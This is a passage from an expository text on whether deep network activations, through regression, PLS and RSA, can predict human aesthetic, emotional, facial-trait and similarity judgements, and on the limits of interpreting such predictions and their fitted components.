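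The second row doesn't show that language is irrelevant either. GPT2 received only CLIP's features, so it could not have added information about a particular photograph. It could have rearranged the information in those features so that a weighted sum predicted the ratings better, but it didn't. However, CLIP had learned from captions, so its features may already have contained most of the benefit of language.

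### Traits in a network that recognises faces

A network can contain information that its task doesn't require. In *Social Trait Information in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Trained for Face Identification*, Parde, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on 494,414 photographs to tell 10,575 people apart. They asked whether it also contained the information behind first impressions, such as whether a stranger looks warm or anxious. They aimed only to predict these impressions, which may be quite wrong about the stranger's personality.

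Participants rated 280 photographs of 192 people on 18 traits, with about 20 ratings per photograph. All the faces were white and had neutral expressions. Several traits got nearly the same ratings, so the researchers merged those, leaving 11. They used linear regression to predict all 11 from the 512 activations in one of the network's last layers. Each test left out one photograph, along with any others of the same person.

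The researchers compared each photograph's predicted trait profile with its actual one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.353, compared with 0.078 for shuffled ratings, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached the real value. The network also predicted each individual trait better than chance, with the best results for impulsive, anxious and warm. This is clear evidence that the network's activations contain information about the ratings, though a similarity of 0.353 is far from a close match.

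When Parde and colleagues removed the 27.5% of activations that contributed least to the regression, the similarity rose to 0.533. This figure is probably too high, because they kept removing activations until the prediction score started to fall and then reported the best score. They also compared it with shuffled data that had not gone through the same selection.

A network trained on identity retains this information because some of the features that identify a face also influence how people judge it. Eye shape, for example, helps to identify someone, and people tend to see wide eyes as trustworthy. A regression can then use the same activations to predict trait ratings. Networks trained for other tasks can also hold trait information. Parde and colleagues describe earlier work by Song and colleagues in which an object-recognition network predicted trait ratings better than a face-identification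 network did, though the faces in that study also differed in expression and lighting.

Some theories of the brain assign identity and social impressions to separate pathways. Parde and colleagues conclude only that this division isn't computationally necessary, since one set of features in the network can support both. Their result doesn't establish whether people's brains use one set for both, or whether the prediction would hold for a different collection of faces.

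### Liking for paintings

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, compared a network with a model that uses named features. While in a brain scanner, six people each rated how much they liked 1,000 paintings, from 0 to 3. The predictions described here are of these ratings, not of brain activity.

The named features included simple measurements, such as average hue and contrast, and four judgements from people with experience of art: how abstract, dynamic, warm and emotionally positive each painting was. A weighted sum of these features, with separate weights for each person, predicted all six people's ratings better than chance. VGG16 did too, with similar accuracy. Unlike the networks in Conwell and colleagues' study, this VGG16 had been trained further on average ratings of art after learning to recognise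 objects. Its success therefore doesn't show that object recognition alone provides enough information.

The researchers then tested whether the named features could be decoded from VGG16's layers. Hue and saturation became harder to decode in later layers, while abstractness and dynamism became easier. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the network may use features similar to those in their own model. That is possible, but decoding only shows that the features are present. A network can represent how abstract a painting is without this affecting its rating, just as the face network represents trustworthiness but never outputs a trustworthiness rating. Iigaya was more cautious in a Caltech article about the group's earlier study, saying that researchers don't know exactly how such a network solves its task.

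In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) predicted five people's average ratings of 477 paintings from either 11 measured properties, such as symmetry, or 2,048 activations of an object-recognition network. For abstract paintings, using the activations instead of the measured properties increased R² from 0.09 to 0.39 for beauty but hardly changed it for liking (0.275 against 0.277). The activations were passed through a second, nonlinear network, whereas the measured properties went through an ordinary regression, so the gain for beauty could come from the activations or from the extra processing. Results like this can show that the information is present, but not that a weighted sum is enough to recover it.

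### When looks stand in for meaning

One objection to Conwell and colleagues is that a photograph's appearance is correlated with its meaning. Suppose people dislike a picture of a gun because they know what guns do. A network can learn features that respond to guns without representing what guns do, and the regression can give those features a negative weight. The network's features then predict a judgement that depended on information the network doesn't contain.

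This effect could be large. If the subject of a photograph accounted for 44% of the variance in mean valence, the predictions of a network that recognised only the subject would have a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings. Conwell and colleagues found the same average correlation for object-recognition networks.

Some evidence suggests that an image's subject matter strongly affects its ratings. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), average beauty ratings depended more on whether people liked an image's content and would share it than on composition, light or colour. Bethi and colleagues describe a similar finding by Sidhu and colleagues, who predicted ratings of paintings much better from how emotional and meaningful people found them than from measured properties of the image. Neither result is decisive, because finding a picture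 beautiful may lead someone to say they like its content.

Conwell and colleagues' main reply is that the networks don't need to be taught categories. They tested 22 self-supervised networks, which learn without labels such as "gun", for instance by matching two altered copies of the same image. These networks' average correlation with the ratings was 0.688, compared with 0.685 for networks trained with labels. In their abstract, Conwell and colleagues attribute the predictions to "rich, preconceptual abstraction" learned from visual experience.

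The reply answers the version of the objection in which the information comes from human labels, but not the version about guns. A self-supervised network can still group guns together because they look alike, and the researchers say they can't rule out this kind of implicit category learning. Many of the features that predict ratings in these networks may also predict categories. "Preconceptual" fairly describes how the networks were trained, but the raters may still have been using concepts.

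I think a better reply would start with the results within single kinds of image. For the faces in the second set, the average correlation was 0.88. Those images all show faces, so recognising the object can't explain the result. The correlation was also high for landscapes in OASIS, at 0.76. The networks must therefore contain information about differences within a category as well as between categories. Some differences within a category still carry meaning, such as a person's apparent age. The correlation was lowest for art, at 0.45. That would make sense if art depended more on interpretation, but people also agree much less about art, so there is less for any model to predict.

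Another test is whether a regression fitted to one set of images predicts the ratings of another. For landscapes it did, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.47, depending on which set was used for fitting. The predictions of a regression fitted to faces had an average correlation of only 0.06 with beauty ratings across the OASIS categories. So the networks contain enough information to predict the beauty ratings of both faces and landscapes, but the regression has to combine it differently for each. These results show no sign of one general direction for beauty in the networks.

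### How much is left for thought and the body

Conwell and colleagues also use their results to argue about what causes feelings. They write that if perceptual computations predict most of the explainable variance, the argument that thought is the main determinant "seems quite a bit less tenable". This doesn't follow from showing that the information is enough.

A problem with this view is that two explanations can account for the same variance. To use invented numbers, suppose visual features explain 55% of the variance in ratings, people's judgements of meaning explain 60%, and the two together explain 65%. Visual features then add only 5 points to what meaning explains, meaning adds 10 points to what visual features explain, and 50 points are shared. Proponents of either explanation could say that it accounts for most of the variance. The 55% score is an upper limit on what visual features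 contribute uniquely, but it doesn't limit meaning to explaining the remaining 45%.

The same problem affects the argument about the body. Suppose a photograph of a snake makes people's hearts beat faster, and the faster heartbeat makes them rate the photograph as unpleasant. The photograph still predicts the rating, because it starts this chain of causes. A network without a body can therefore predict the ratings well even if the heartbeat is an essential step for people. The study does show that a system can reach similar average ratings without a body, which counts against any theory that rules this out.

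Other researchers make the same jump. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, fairly simple visual features predicted moment-to-moment beauty ratings of two films, including ratings by other viewers. The researchers take this as evidence that aesthetic experience is rooted in perception. That may well be true, but visual features could also predict the ratings if viewers were responding to the places and events on the screen.

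The claim also depends on whose ratings the network predicts. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each person's ratings, the average correlation fell to 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, the correlations for individual raters ranged from −0.08 to 0.67, and the ratings of people with more typical tastes were easier to predict. Some of this fall is noise, since each person rated only about 225 photographs. Bethi and colleagues also found individual ratings much harder to predict than average ratings, and they too suspect that noise and a shortage of data are the reasons.

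In Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*, John O'Doherty, who worked with Iigaya on the art studies, suggests that the part of taste they couldn't predict may relate to what a painting means to a particular person and to that person's past experiences. If one person loves a photograph of a lake because they grew up beside it, that barely affects the mean of 100 ratings. Predicting the mean well therefore gives little evidence about how much such associations matter to any one rater.

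## The view that prediction leaves the mechanism open

Both views above treat a good prediction as evidence about how people could reach their judgements, though they disagree about how much it shows. Sceptics accept the predictions but deny that they favour any particular mechanism. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though one has a circuit and the other has gears.

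Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. It affects every science to some degree, so by itself it is a weak objection to neural networks. Bowers and colleagues make a stronger one. They argue that networks often reach the right output in ways people never do, and that the usual scores don't reveal this. They write about object recognition, and most of their evidence comes from classification and brain recordings, but the argument applies to any regression on activations, including one that predicts ratings.

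### How the wrong feature earns a good score

Features in natural photographs tend to occur together. A snake, for example, has a distinctive shape and scaly skin, and is often lying on the ground. Suppose people's ratings depend only on shape, and a network represents only texture. If shape and texture correlate at 0.8 across the photographs, the network's predictions will correlate at 0.8 with the ratings, even though the network has no information about shape except through texture.

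Held-out items don't protect against this. Cross-validation tests whether a relationship holds in similar photographs. Shape and texture go together in the held-out photographs too, because these come from the same collection as the rest, so the prediction will be just as good there.

Networks can also rely on features that people barely notice. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, who added single pixels, or small clouds of them, to photographs so that the pixels indicated the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixels and ignored the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixel.

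Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network like this could still look brain-like by using RSA to compare it with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques. They could raise or lower the match by choosing where to put the pixel patches. When the distances between patches followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' cortex, the pixel network matched the cortex as well as networks trained on natural photographs did. In unpublished work, the same group found that regression scores also rose drastically when the images contained the patches.

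This shows that a completely different mechanism can produce a high score, but not how often it does. The researchers used the monkeys' data to place the patches, and ordinary photographs have no such patches. The Bayesian calculation in the section on candidate mechanisms requires an estimate of how often a network with a different mechanism predicts well, which can't be obtained from one carefully built example.

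Bowers and colleagues also object that Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data, averages over all the test images to give a single score. Some of its data come from experiments that varied one thing at a time, such as whether objects were shown as photographs or line drawings, and the average discards those comparisons. Bowers and colleagues would rather give models "severe" tests, which a model is likely to fail if it is wrong in some relevant way.

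Their last complaint is that these rankings only include theories that take photographs as input. The psychological theory of recognition by components explains many experimental findings about how people recognise objects, but it began as a set of ideas rather than a program, so nobody could score it. The same would be true of a theory that people rate a picture by how it bears on their goals. A network can therefore be the best predictor of pleasantness simply because the comparison left out the other theories.

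### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2023 with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom accept much of the criticism and disagree mainly about what to do next.

Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, agree that networks often miss what earlier research discovered about perception. They want to keep deep learning but change the stimuli and tasks so that networks have to do what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Slagter (2023) thinks the problem starts with feeding images to a network that begins as a blank slate, because human perception is active and guided from the top down.

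*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that the mismatch between the networks' strategies and human strategies is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. This counts against the argument from the training task, which implies that a network that performs the task better should be a better candidate mechanism. The commentary still proposes building better networks with different training data and learning algorithms.

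Anderson, Storrs and Fleming (2023), in *Where do the hypotheses come from?*, agree that ranking very complex models on small, arbitrary datasets is unlikely to be satisfying. But they point out that researchers need hypotheses before they can run controlled experiments, and that networks can supply them. Their example is human judgements of gloss. How glossy a surface looks depends partly on its shape and the lighting, so people make systematic mistakes. A network trained to report the true gloss failed to predict these judgements, but networks trained without labels to summarise and predict images made the same pattern of correct judgements and errors as people.

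Shared mistakes are better evidence than a high overall score, because any two accurate systems agree where both are right, whatever their mechanisms, but their accuracy doesn't explain why they make the same mistakes. The two kinds of network also made different predictions, and only one kind matched people. This is still prediction, so a sceptic can say that another mechanism might produce the same mistakes, but fewer mechanisms would do that than would produce a high overall score. Anderson, Storrs and Fleming also recommend having a computer select the images on which competing models disagree most, since people aren't always good at finding them.

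### Nine networks with nearly the same score

The first evidence that can help decide between the views is whether different models get different scores. If quite different networks score the same, the score gives no reason to prefer one of them as a mechanism.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) tested this with brain activity in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 images and measured how differently the inferotemporal cortex responded to each pair of images. They tried to predict these differences from nine object-recognition networks with 8 to 201 layers and about 1 million to 138 million parameters.

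The researchers reduced each layer to 100 principal components and weighted each component, so that some could count more than others when two images were compared. They also weighted the layers. They fitted all the weights on one set of people and images and calculated the scores on another.

The trained networks explained roughly 20% of the explainable variance without the weights on components (the paper gives both 19% and 21%) and 48% with them. Fitting also reduced the number of network pairs that differed by more than a threshold based on the variation between people, from 8 of 36 to none.

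Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared features matter more than their differences. All nine networks process images through many layers of nonlinear filters, each covering a limited part of the image. A supporter of the candidate-mechanism view can treat this shared design as the candidate. A sceptic can reply that the fitting removed any differences between the networks, and the data are consistent with both interpretations.

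The data were also too weak to separate good models, so finding no difference between them is not good evidence that there is none. Even at the noise ceiling, the squared correlation was only 0.16 (a correlation of 0.4). The researchers also found no significant relation between how well a network recognises objects and how well it predicts the cortex after fitting. But this is not good evidence that the two are unrelated, because the correlation was 0.32 and, with nine networks, it would have to be about 0.67 to reach significance in an ordinary test.

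The fitting is flexible enough that the same nine networks could also predict the primary visual cortex well, although its pattern of responses is very different from that of the inferotemporal cortex. Fitting can therefore make good networks look alike, but it can't make every set of activations predict well. Untrained networks reached only 21% even after fitting. The choice of layer also mattered, with the best layers about halfway through the networks for the primary visual cortex and about 70% of the way through for the inferotemporal cortex.

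Rankings can also depend on the dataset. Bowers and colleagues report that scores on Brain-Score's two tests of primary visual cortex correlate at only 0.42 across networks. One network ranked in the top ten on the first test, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on the second, with a score of 0.245.

### Reweighting features to match similarity ratings

Fitting also changes the match between networks and human ratings. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* predicts how similar people will say two images are. The unfitted version is the plain sum of products described earlier. The fitted version gives each unit $k$ a weight $w_k$:

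$$s_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\, f_{ik}\, f_{jk}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $k$ for image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the predicted similarity of images $i$ and $j$. Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to grass. A bear on grass has activations (1, 2) and a frog on grass has (−1, 2). With equal weights of 1, the predicted similarity is −1 + 4 = 3, mostly because both images contain grass. With weights of 2 for fur and 0.25 for grass, the predicted similarity falls to −2 + 1 = −1. The network's features haven't changed, but the prediction now depends more on the animals than on the background.

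The researchers fit the weights to the ratings by ridge regression, separately for each of six sets of 120 images. The table gives R² for VGG, the best network.

| Images | Unweighted | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Reported reliability of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
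| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The paper's main result is the score on new pairs, but the score on new images, which holds out whole images, is a better test. Each image belongs to 119 pairs, so if researchers hold out pairs at random, the regression has usually been fitted to other pairs containing the same images. It can learn, for instance, that people find one odd chair unlike everything else. For furniture and the "various" set, the score on new pairs is even higher than the reported reliability of the ratings. On average, reweighting raises R² from 0.37 to 0.68 on new pairs but only to 0.49 on new images, so about 40% of the improvement remains.

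Weights fitted to one set of images also predicted ratings for the other sets poorly. Weights fitted to animals gave an R² of 0.02 for furniture, compared with 0.19 without weights. Weights fitted to five sets together did much better on the sixth, with scores from 0.53 to 0.63. The score for fruits (0.63) is hard to explain, because it is higher than both the reliability of those ratings and the score of weights fitted to fruits themselves.

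In a second experiment, the researchers used the weights to sort new images into categories, and people learned these categories more easily than ones based on the unweighted activations. This result further supports the weights because they improved predictions of a different behaviour, with images that were not used to fit them.

The researchers compare the weights to attention, since people judging fruit may attend to some features and ignore others. If that is right, the network has roughly the right features and people just use them in different proportions. But the successful predictor is the network plus thousands of weights fitted to human ratings, and a sceptic can credit much of the improvement to the weights. The same applies to PLS, which changes how much each unit contributes so that the prediction fits human ratings.

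### Models that tie without fitted weights

Fitting does not explain every tie between models. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, compared 16 models without fitting separate weights for any model's units. They asked 26 people to arrange 232 pairs of computer-generated faces on a large touchscreen by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

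The faces came from the Basel Face Model, a graphics program based on three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. It describes each face by a list of coordinates for its shape and its texture, which includes colouring. For two faces with coordinates $a_k$ and $b_k$, the simplest prediction of how different they look is the straight-line distance:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}$$

This distance did nearly as well as the best deep network, a version of VGG trained to recognise people. Only that network and a statistical model of face photographs did significantly better on the first set of faces, and only two deep networks did on the second. Even GIST, a much older and simpler summary of an image, was a strong predictor.

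The near-tie probably arose mainly because all the faces were shown from the front in the same light. The models therefore made mostly similar predictions, which correlated at 0.81 on average. Each model explained very little variance that the others couldn't, and a weighted combination of all 16 did no better than the best one alone. Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge that varying the view or lighting might expose failures in the networks.

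The distance isn't a complete rival mechanism either, because it uses the exact coordinates that generated the faces, whereas a person or a network has to work from the image. It may describe which differences between faces matter to people, but it doesn't explain how people extract those differences from an image.

Prediction scores can sometimes separate models clearly. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) had 16 people arrange 92 pictures of objects by similarity. Category labels from other people, such as "animal" or "face", predicted the arrangements significantly better than any layer of AlexNet or VGG16 did, even after the researchers reweighted the layers.

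This result counts against those two networks as full accounts of how people judge similarity. The labels predicted the judgements best in this study, but they explain less than the networks about how people get from picture to judgement, because they came from people who had already recognised the objects. All but one of the participants also said they had sorted the pictures by category, so the task may have favoured the labels.

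### Asking regression to find a model researchers already know

When two models predict human data equally well, the tie is hard to interpret because nobody knows the true mechanism. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced brain recordings with the activations of networks whose design they knew. They checked whether the usual comparison methods, including linear regression, could identify the right design among several candidates. The methods' success varied considerably and depended on factors unrelated to the true design, such as the choice of images.

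A researcher could run the same check for pleasantness by using one network in place of the raters. A fixed weighted sum of its activations, with as much noise added as the real ratings contain, would serve as the artificial "ratings" of the 900 photographs. The researcher would then predict these ratings from each candidate network, including a separately trained copy of the one that produced them. If the copy scored 0.95 and a network of a quite different design scored 0.93, a score of 0.93 on real ratings would provide very little evidence about design.

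The known-model test challenges the candidate-mechanism view more than a tie on human data does. When several networks predict people equally well, their supporters can say that all of them share the part of the mechanism that matters. In the known-model test, the researcher can check this claim against the true design. The test is evidence about whether the method could detect a resemblance between networks and people, not about whether one exists.

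### How the spectrum of the activations affects the score

The correct network can even score lower than an incorrect one in such a comparison, because a regression score depends on how the activations vary as well as on what information they contain. A layer's spectrum is the set of variances along its principal components.

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients most along low-variance directions, as in the two-unit example from the section on PLS, so it can more easily use information along high-variance directions.

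Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, apply a general version of this idea to predictions of brain activity. If the target is a noise-free weighted sum of the activations, the expected error on new items, as a fraction of the target's variance, is approximately

$$E=\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_j\frac{c_j}{(n\,\ell_j+\kappa)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items used for fitting, $\ell_j$ is the variance of the activations along direction $j$, and $c_j$ is the share of the target's variance that lies along that direction. The other two quantities depend on the spectrum, the ridge penalty $\lambda$ and $n$:

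$$\kappa=\lambda+\kappa\sum_j\frac{\ell_j}{n\,\ell_j+\kappa},\qquad \gamma=n\sum_j\frac{\ell_j^2}{(n\,\ell_j+\kappa)^2}$$

The number $\kappa$ works like a penalty that remains even when $\lambda$ is zero, because there are too few items to determine every direction. Where $n\ell_j$ is much larger than $\kappa$, the regression learns the direction, which then adds almost nothing to the error. Where $n\ell_j$ is much smaller, nearly all of the share $c_j$ stays in the error. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the extra error caused by mistaking unlearned directions for learned ones.

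Suppose network 1 has exactly the features people use, but its activations vary equally along all 4,096 directions. With 810 training photographs and no penalty, the formula reduces to

$$E=1-\frac{n}{4096}=1-\frac{810}{4096}\approx 0.80$$

With 810 photographs, the regression can learn only 810 of the 4,096 directions in network 1's activations, so its held-out R² is only about 0.20, even though a weighted sum of these activations would give every rating exactly. Suppose network 2 lacks the right features, but nearly all its variance lies along one direction that correlates with the ratings at 0.8. One coefficient is easy to estimate, so network 2's R² will be close to 0.64. The regression would therefore rank network 2 far above network 1, although network 1 is the one with the right features.

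These spectra are extreme, and real layers lie in between. More directions can also help, because some combination of them is then more likely to fit the target. Bowers and colleagues cite a study by Elmoznino and Bonner, which found that networks predicted visual cortex better in monkeys and people when their activations took more principal components to describe. This held after the researchers controlled for the number of units, the depth of the layer and the training. So whether many directions raise or lower a score depends on how many items there are and where the target lies.

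Canatar and colleagues found that different combinations of spectrum and alignment can produce similarly low errors. Two networks may therefore have the same score for different reasons, one because the target lies along its strongest directions and the other because its spectrum is more favourable. Researchers can check this by reporting $\ell_j$ and $c_j$ along with the score, which requires no new data.

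### What carries over to ratings

Only some of these studies used human judgements, and none of them predicted a separate rating for each item, as in the running case.

| Study | What it predicts | Weights fitted to human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storrs and colleagues | Brain activity | One per component and per layer | Nine networks score alike |
| *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence* | Similarity ratings | One per unit | Average R² rises from 0.37 to 0.49 on new images |
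| Jozwik and colleagues, 2022 | Judged differences between faces | None for separate units | A simple distance nearly ties with the best network |
| Jozwik and colleagues, 2017 | Judged similarity of objects | One per unit, filter or label | Category labels beat both networks |

The studies by Han and colleagues and by Canatar and colleagues are about predicting brain responses, though Han and colleagues used networks in place of brains. The formulas apply unchanged to ratings, because they work for any column of numbers, but the effect sizes don't carry over. For example, the results of Storrs and colleagues don't show that fitting doubles the match between networks and pleasantness ratings.

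Ratings contain much less noise than brain scans, so they should reveal smaller differences between models. The noise ceiling is a correlation of about 0.98 for the OASIS ratings, compared with about 0.4 for the brain data of Storrs and colleagues. But each photograph has only one mean rating, so the 900 photographs supply 900 numbers, while similarity judgements could supply 404,550, one for each pair. A network can predict which photographs people find pleasant and still be quite wrong about which ones they find alike.

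The results of Conwell and colleagues are also mixed. The scores clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones, so they rule out some models. But networks trained with labels and networks trained without them scored almost the same, although they had learned in quite different ways. The 900 ordinary photographs therefore don't show which kind of training produces features more like people's. Photographs chosen because the two kinds of network predict different ratings for them might show this.

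## Whether the latent components can be interpreted

Researchers often examine the fitted regression and try to name its components, because a prediction score doesn't show which features a network has in common with people. Suppose a PLS regression on VGG16's activations predicts how frightening people find a set of photographs, and one component accounts for most of its predictive accuracy. The photographs that score highest on this component show snakes, growling dogs and people with guns. A researcher might call it a fear component on that basis.

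If a component is named "fear", readers will usually take this to mean that it tracks fear rather than disgust, excitement or darkness, and that the network itself represents fear. Good prediction doesn't establish either of these. The name is harmless if it only means that the component's scores rise with fear ratings, because the regression has already established that.

### Large weights on irrelevant units

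Naming a component by what the units with the largest weights respond to can be misleading, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about predictions from brain recordings, but the problem affects any weighted sum.

Suppose there are four photographs and two units. Unit A's activation rises with how frightening and how dark a photograph is. Unit B responds only to darkness. All the numbers in the table are centred.

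| Photograph | Fear rating | Darkness | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Subtracting B from A gives the fear ratings exactly, so ordinary regression assigns the units weights of 1 and −1. B's weight is as large in magnitude as A's, although B's activations have no covariance with the ratings. B is useful only because it removes the darkness from A. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that people find bright photographs frightening.

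An irrelevant unit can get a larger weight than a relevant one. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first of two measurements correlates with the target at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two correlates with the target at 0.92 and gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

To find out which units vary with the prediction, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern:

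$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x\,w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat{y})}$$

Here $w$ is the column of weights, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $\Sigma_x$ is the table of covariances between the units. The result for each unit is its covariance with the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. In the example, sums of products can replace the covariances, because the number of photographs cancels out:

$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}20&16\\16&16\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

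The pattern correctly shows that A varies with fear and B doesn't. For several components, the formula for the patterns is $A=\Sigma_x W\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, where $W$ holds one column of weights per component and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance matrix of the component scores.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 measurements each, where they knew which measurements contained the signal. The fitted weights correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76 before conversion, depending on the penalty, and at 0.96 to 0.99 after it. Penalising large weights helped but didn't solve the problem. Some large weights on irrelevant measurements were also much the same in every simulation, so a weight can be stable and statistically significant and still be misleading.

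This may not happen often. In other simulations, based partly on electrical recordings from the brain, irrelevant measurements were unlikely to get a high weight in most cases. But a researcher can't tell from the weights alone whether it has happened in a given case, and the conversion takes very little work.

### What PLS does with the same two units

PLS components are uncorrelated with each other, so the activation pattern of each component is its list of loadings, which PLS already computes. Researchers who want to know which units vary with a component should therefore look at its loadings.

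But the loadings describe only the component PLS found, which may not be the one the researcher has in mind. In the example, B has no covariance with the ratings, so the first component's weights are 1 for A and 0 for B. The component score is therefore A's activation, which mixes fear and darkness and explains 20% of the variance in the ratings. The loadings are 1 for A and 0.8 for B, because B also varies with darkness.

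After deflation, only B has any variation left, so the second component's weights and loadings are both 0 for A and −1 for B. The only unit that varies with this component is therefore unrelated to fear. By the usual standards it would still be the fear component, because it explains the other 80% of the variance and its scores correlate with the fear ratings at 0.89.

In terms of what the photographs show, the first component is fear plus darkness, and the second is 0.8 times fear minus 0.2 times darkness. Adding 0.2 times the first component to the second cancels the darkness and leaves fear, so the regression recovers fear perfectly even though neither component is fear alone.

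### Other components with the same predictions

The same predictions could come from different components. Let $T$ be the table of component scores and $b$ the column of regression coefficients. For any invertible table $R$ that mixes the components,

$$\hat{y}=Tb=(TR)(R^{-1}b)$$

The new components are the columns of $TR$, and their coefficients are $R^{-1}b$. When $R$ preserves lengths and angles, the change is a rotation. In the example, a suitable $R$ turns the two PLS components into one that is purely fear and one that is purely darkness, with coefficients of 1 and 0. These are much easier to name, but they give the same predictions as the originals, so both sets get the same score on held-out items, whichever measure is used.

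PLS takes the direction with the most covariance first, so it returns the same components every time for the same data, apart from their signs. But this rule isn't based on psychology, and there is no particular reason why the components should match the concepts people use.

Rotating the components changes neither the overall prediction nor its activation pattern, so these are safer to interpret than the separate components. But the pattern is less informative than one might hope because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, for ordinary regression it is proportional to each unit's covariance with the target, which researchers could calculate one unit at a time without any regression.

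The conversion also can't separate things that occur together. If frightening photographs tend to be disgusting too, units that respond to disgust will appear in the pattern for fear. In Thieu and Kragel's study of looming, the brain responses predicted from AlexNet correlated about equally with fear, arousal and valence, so there would be no more reason to name a component like that after fear than after arousal or valence. To justify calling it a fear component, a researcher would have to show that it still predicts fear after adjusting for the other ratings, ideally using some photographs that are frightening but not disgusting and others that are disgusting but not frightening.

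### Five components that resist simple names

Watson and Andrews (2024), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects*, tried to interpret PLS components in much more detail than most studies do. Their regression predicted brain responses from the properties people perceive in objects, rather than ratings from network activations, but the difficulty of naming the components applies in both cases.

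Watson and Andrews used data from THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object. Other researchers had derived 66 perceptual dimensions for these objects, such as "food-related" and "metallic/artificial", from about 4.7 million judgements of similarity. They had also scanned the brains of three people looking at 12 images of each of 720 objects. Watson and Andrews averaged the scans for each object, fitted partial least squares (PLS) to 480 objects and tested it on the other 240. In cross-validation within the 480, accuracy levelled off between four and six components, so they kept five.

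These five components explained up to about 48% of the variance in the responses to new objects, compared with up to about 59% for an ordinary regression on all 66 dimensions. That is a fairly small loss for such a large reduction in dimensions. The components' brain maps also looked very similar when the researchers re-estimated them from the held-out objects.

Watson and Andrews then examined each component's loadings, the objects at its two ends, and its correlations with 12 rated properties. These don't always fit the same name. Based on its loadings, the first component could be called "people versus food", since the highest are for dimensions related to bodies and people and the lowest are for food and plants. But that name doesn't explain why its scores were higher for man-made and heavy objects and lower for living ones.

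The fourth component is the closest to a fear component. Weapons, danger and fire are near its negative end, where objects tend to be more arousing and less pleasant. However, that end also includes animals, things that fly and the outdoors in general, and flat paper objects and coarse patterns have the highest loadings at the opposite end. The researchers also report that ratings of pleasantness and arousal each correlated with four of the five components, so neither is specific to this one.

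Watson and Andrews conclude that the components don't match existing theories of object perception in any simple way, and that the visual cortex instead encodes natural variation among objects efficiently. But PLS may have caused some of the mixing of properties within components, since a rotation might give five cleaner components with exactly the same predictions. Watson and Andrews seem right to argue that PLS did not force the brain maps to be smooth or similar in both hemispheres, but it did determine how the properties were divided among the components.

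Watson and Andrews brought in networks only afterwards, using RSA to compare the component scores with the layers of AlexNet and VGG16. Every layer matched the scores significantly, and the best match was the first fully connected layer, near the end of both networks. The second component, which runs from animals and food to large artificial objects, matched the later layers best, and the fourth and fifth components matched least. So the networks group objects in partly the same way as the five components, but this doesn't make the components easier to name.

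### Dimensions learned from choices

Researchers can get more interpretable dimensions by building interpretability into the method. The 66 dimensions in the THINGS data came from a task in which people looked at three images and picked the odd one out. A model gives every object a score on each dimension and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. If $y_i$ is the list of scores for object $i$, the probability that people pair $i$ with $j$ and reject $k$ is

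$$P=\frac{e^{\,y_i\cdot y_j}}{e^{\,y_i\cdot y_j}+e^{\,y_i\cdot y_k}+e^{\,y_j\cdot y_k}}$$

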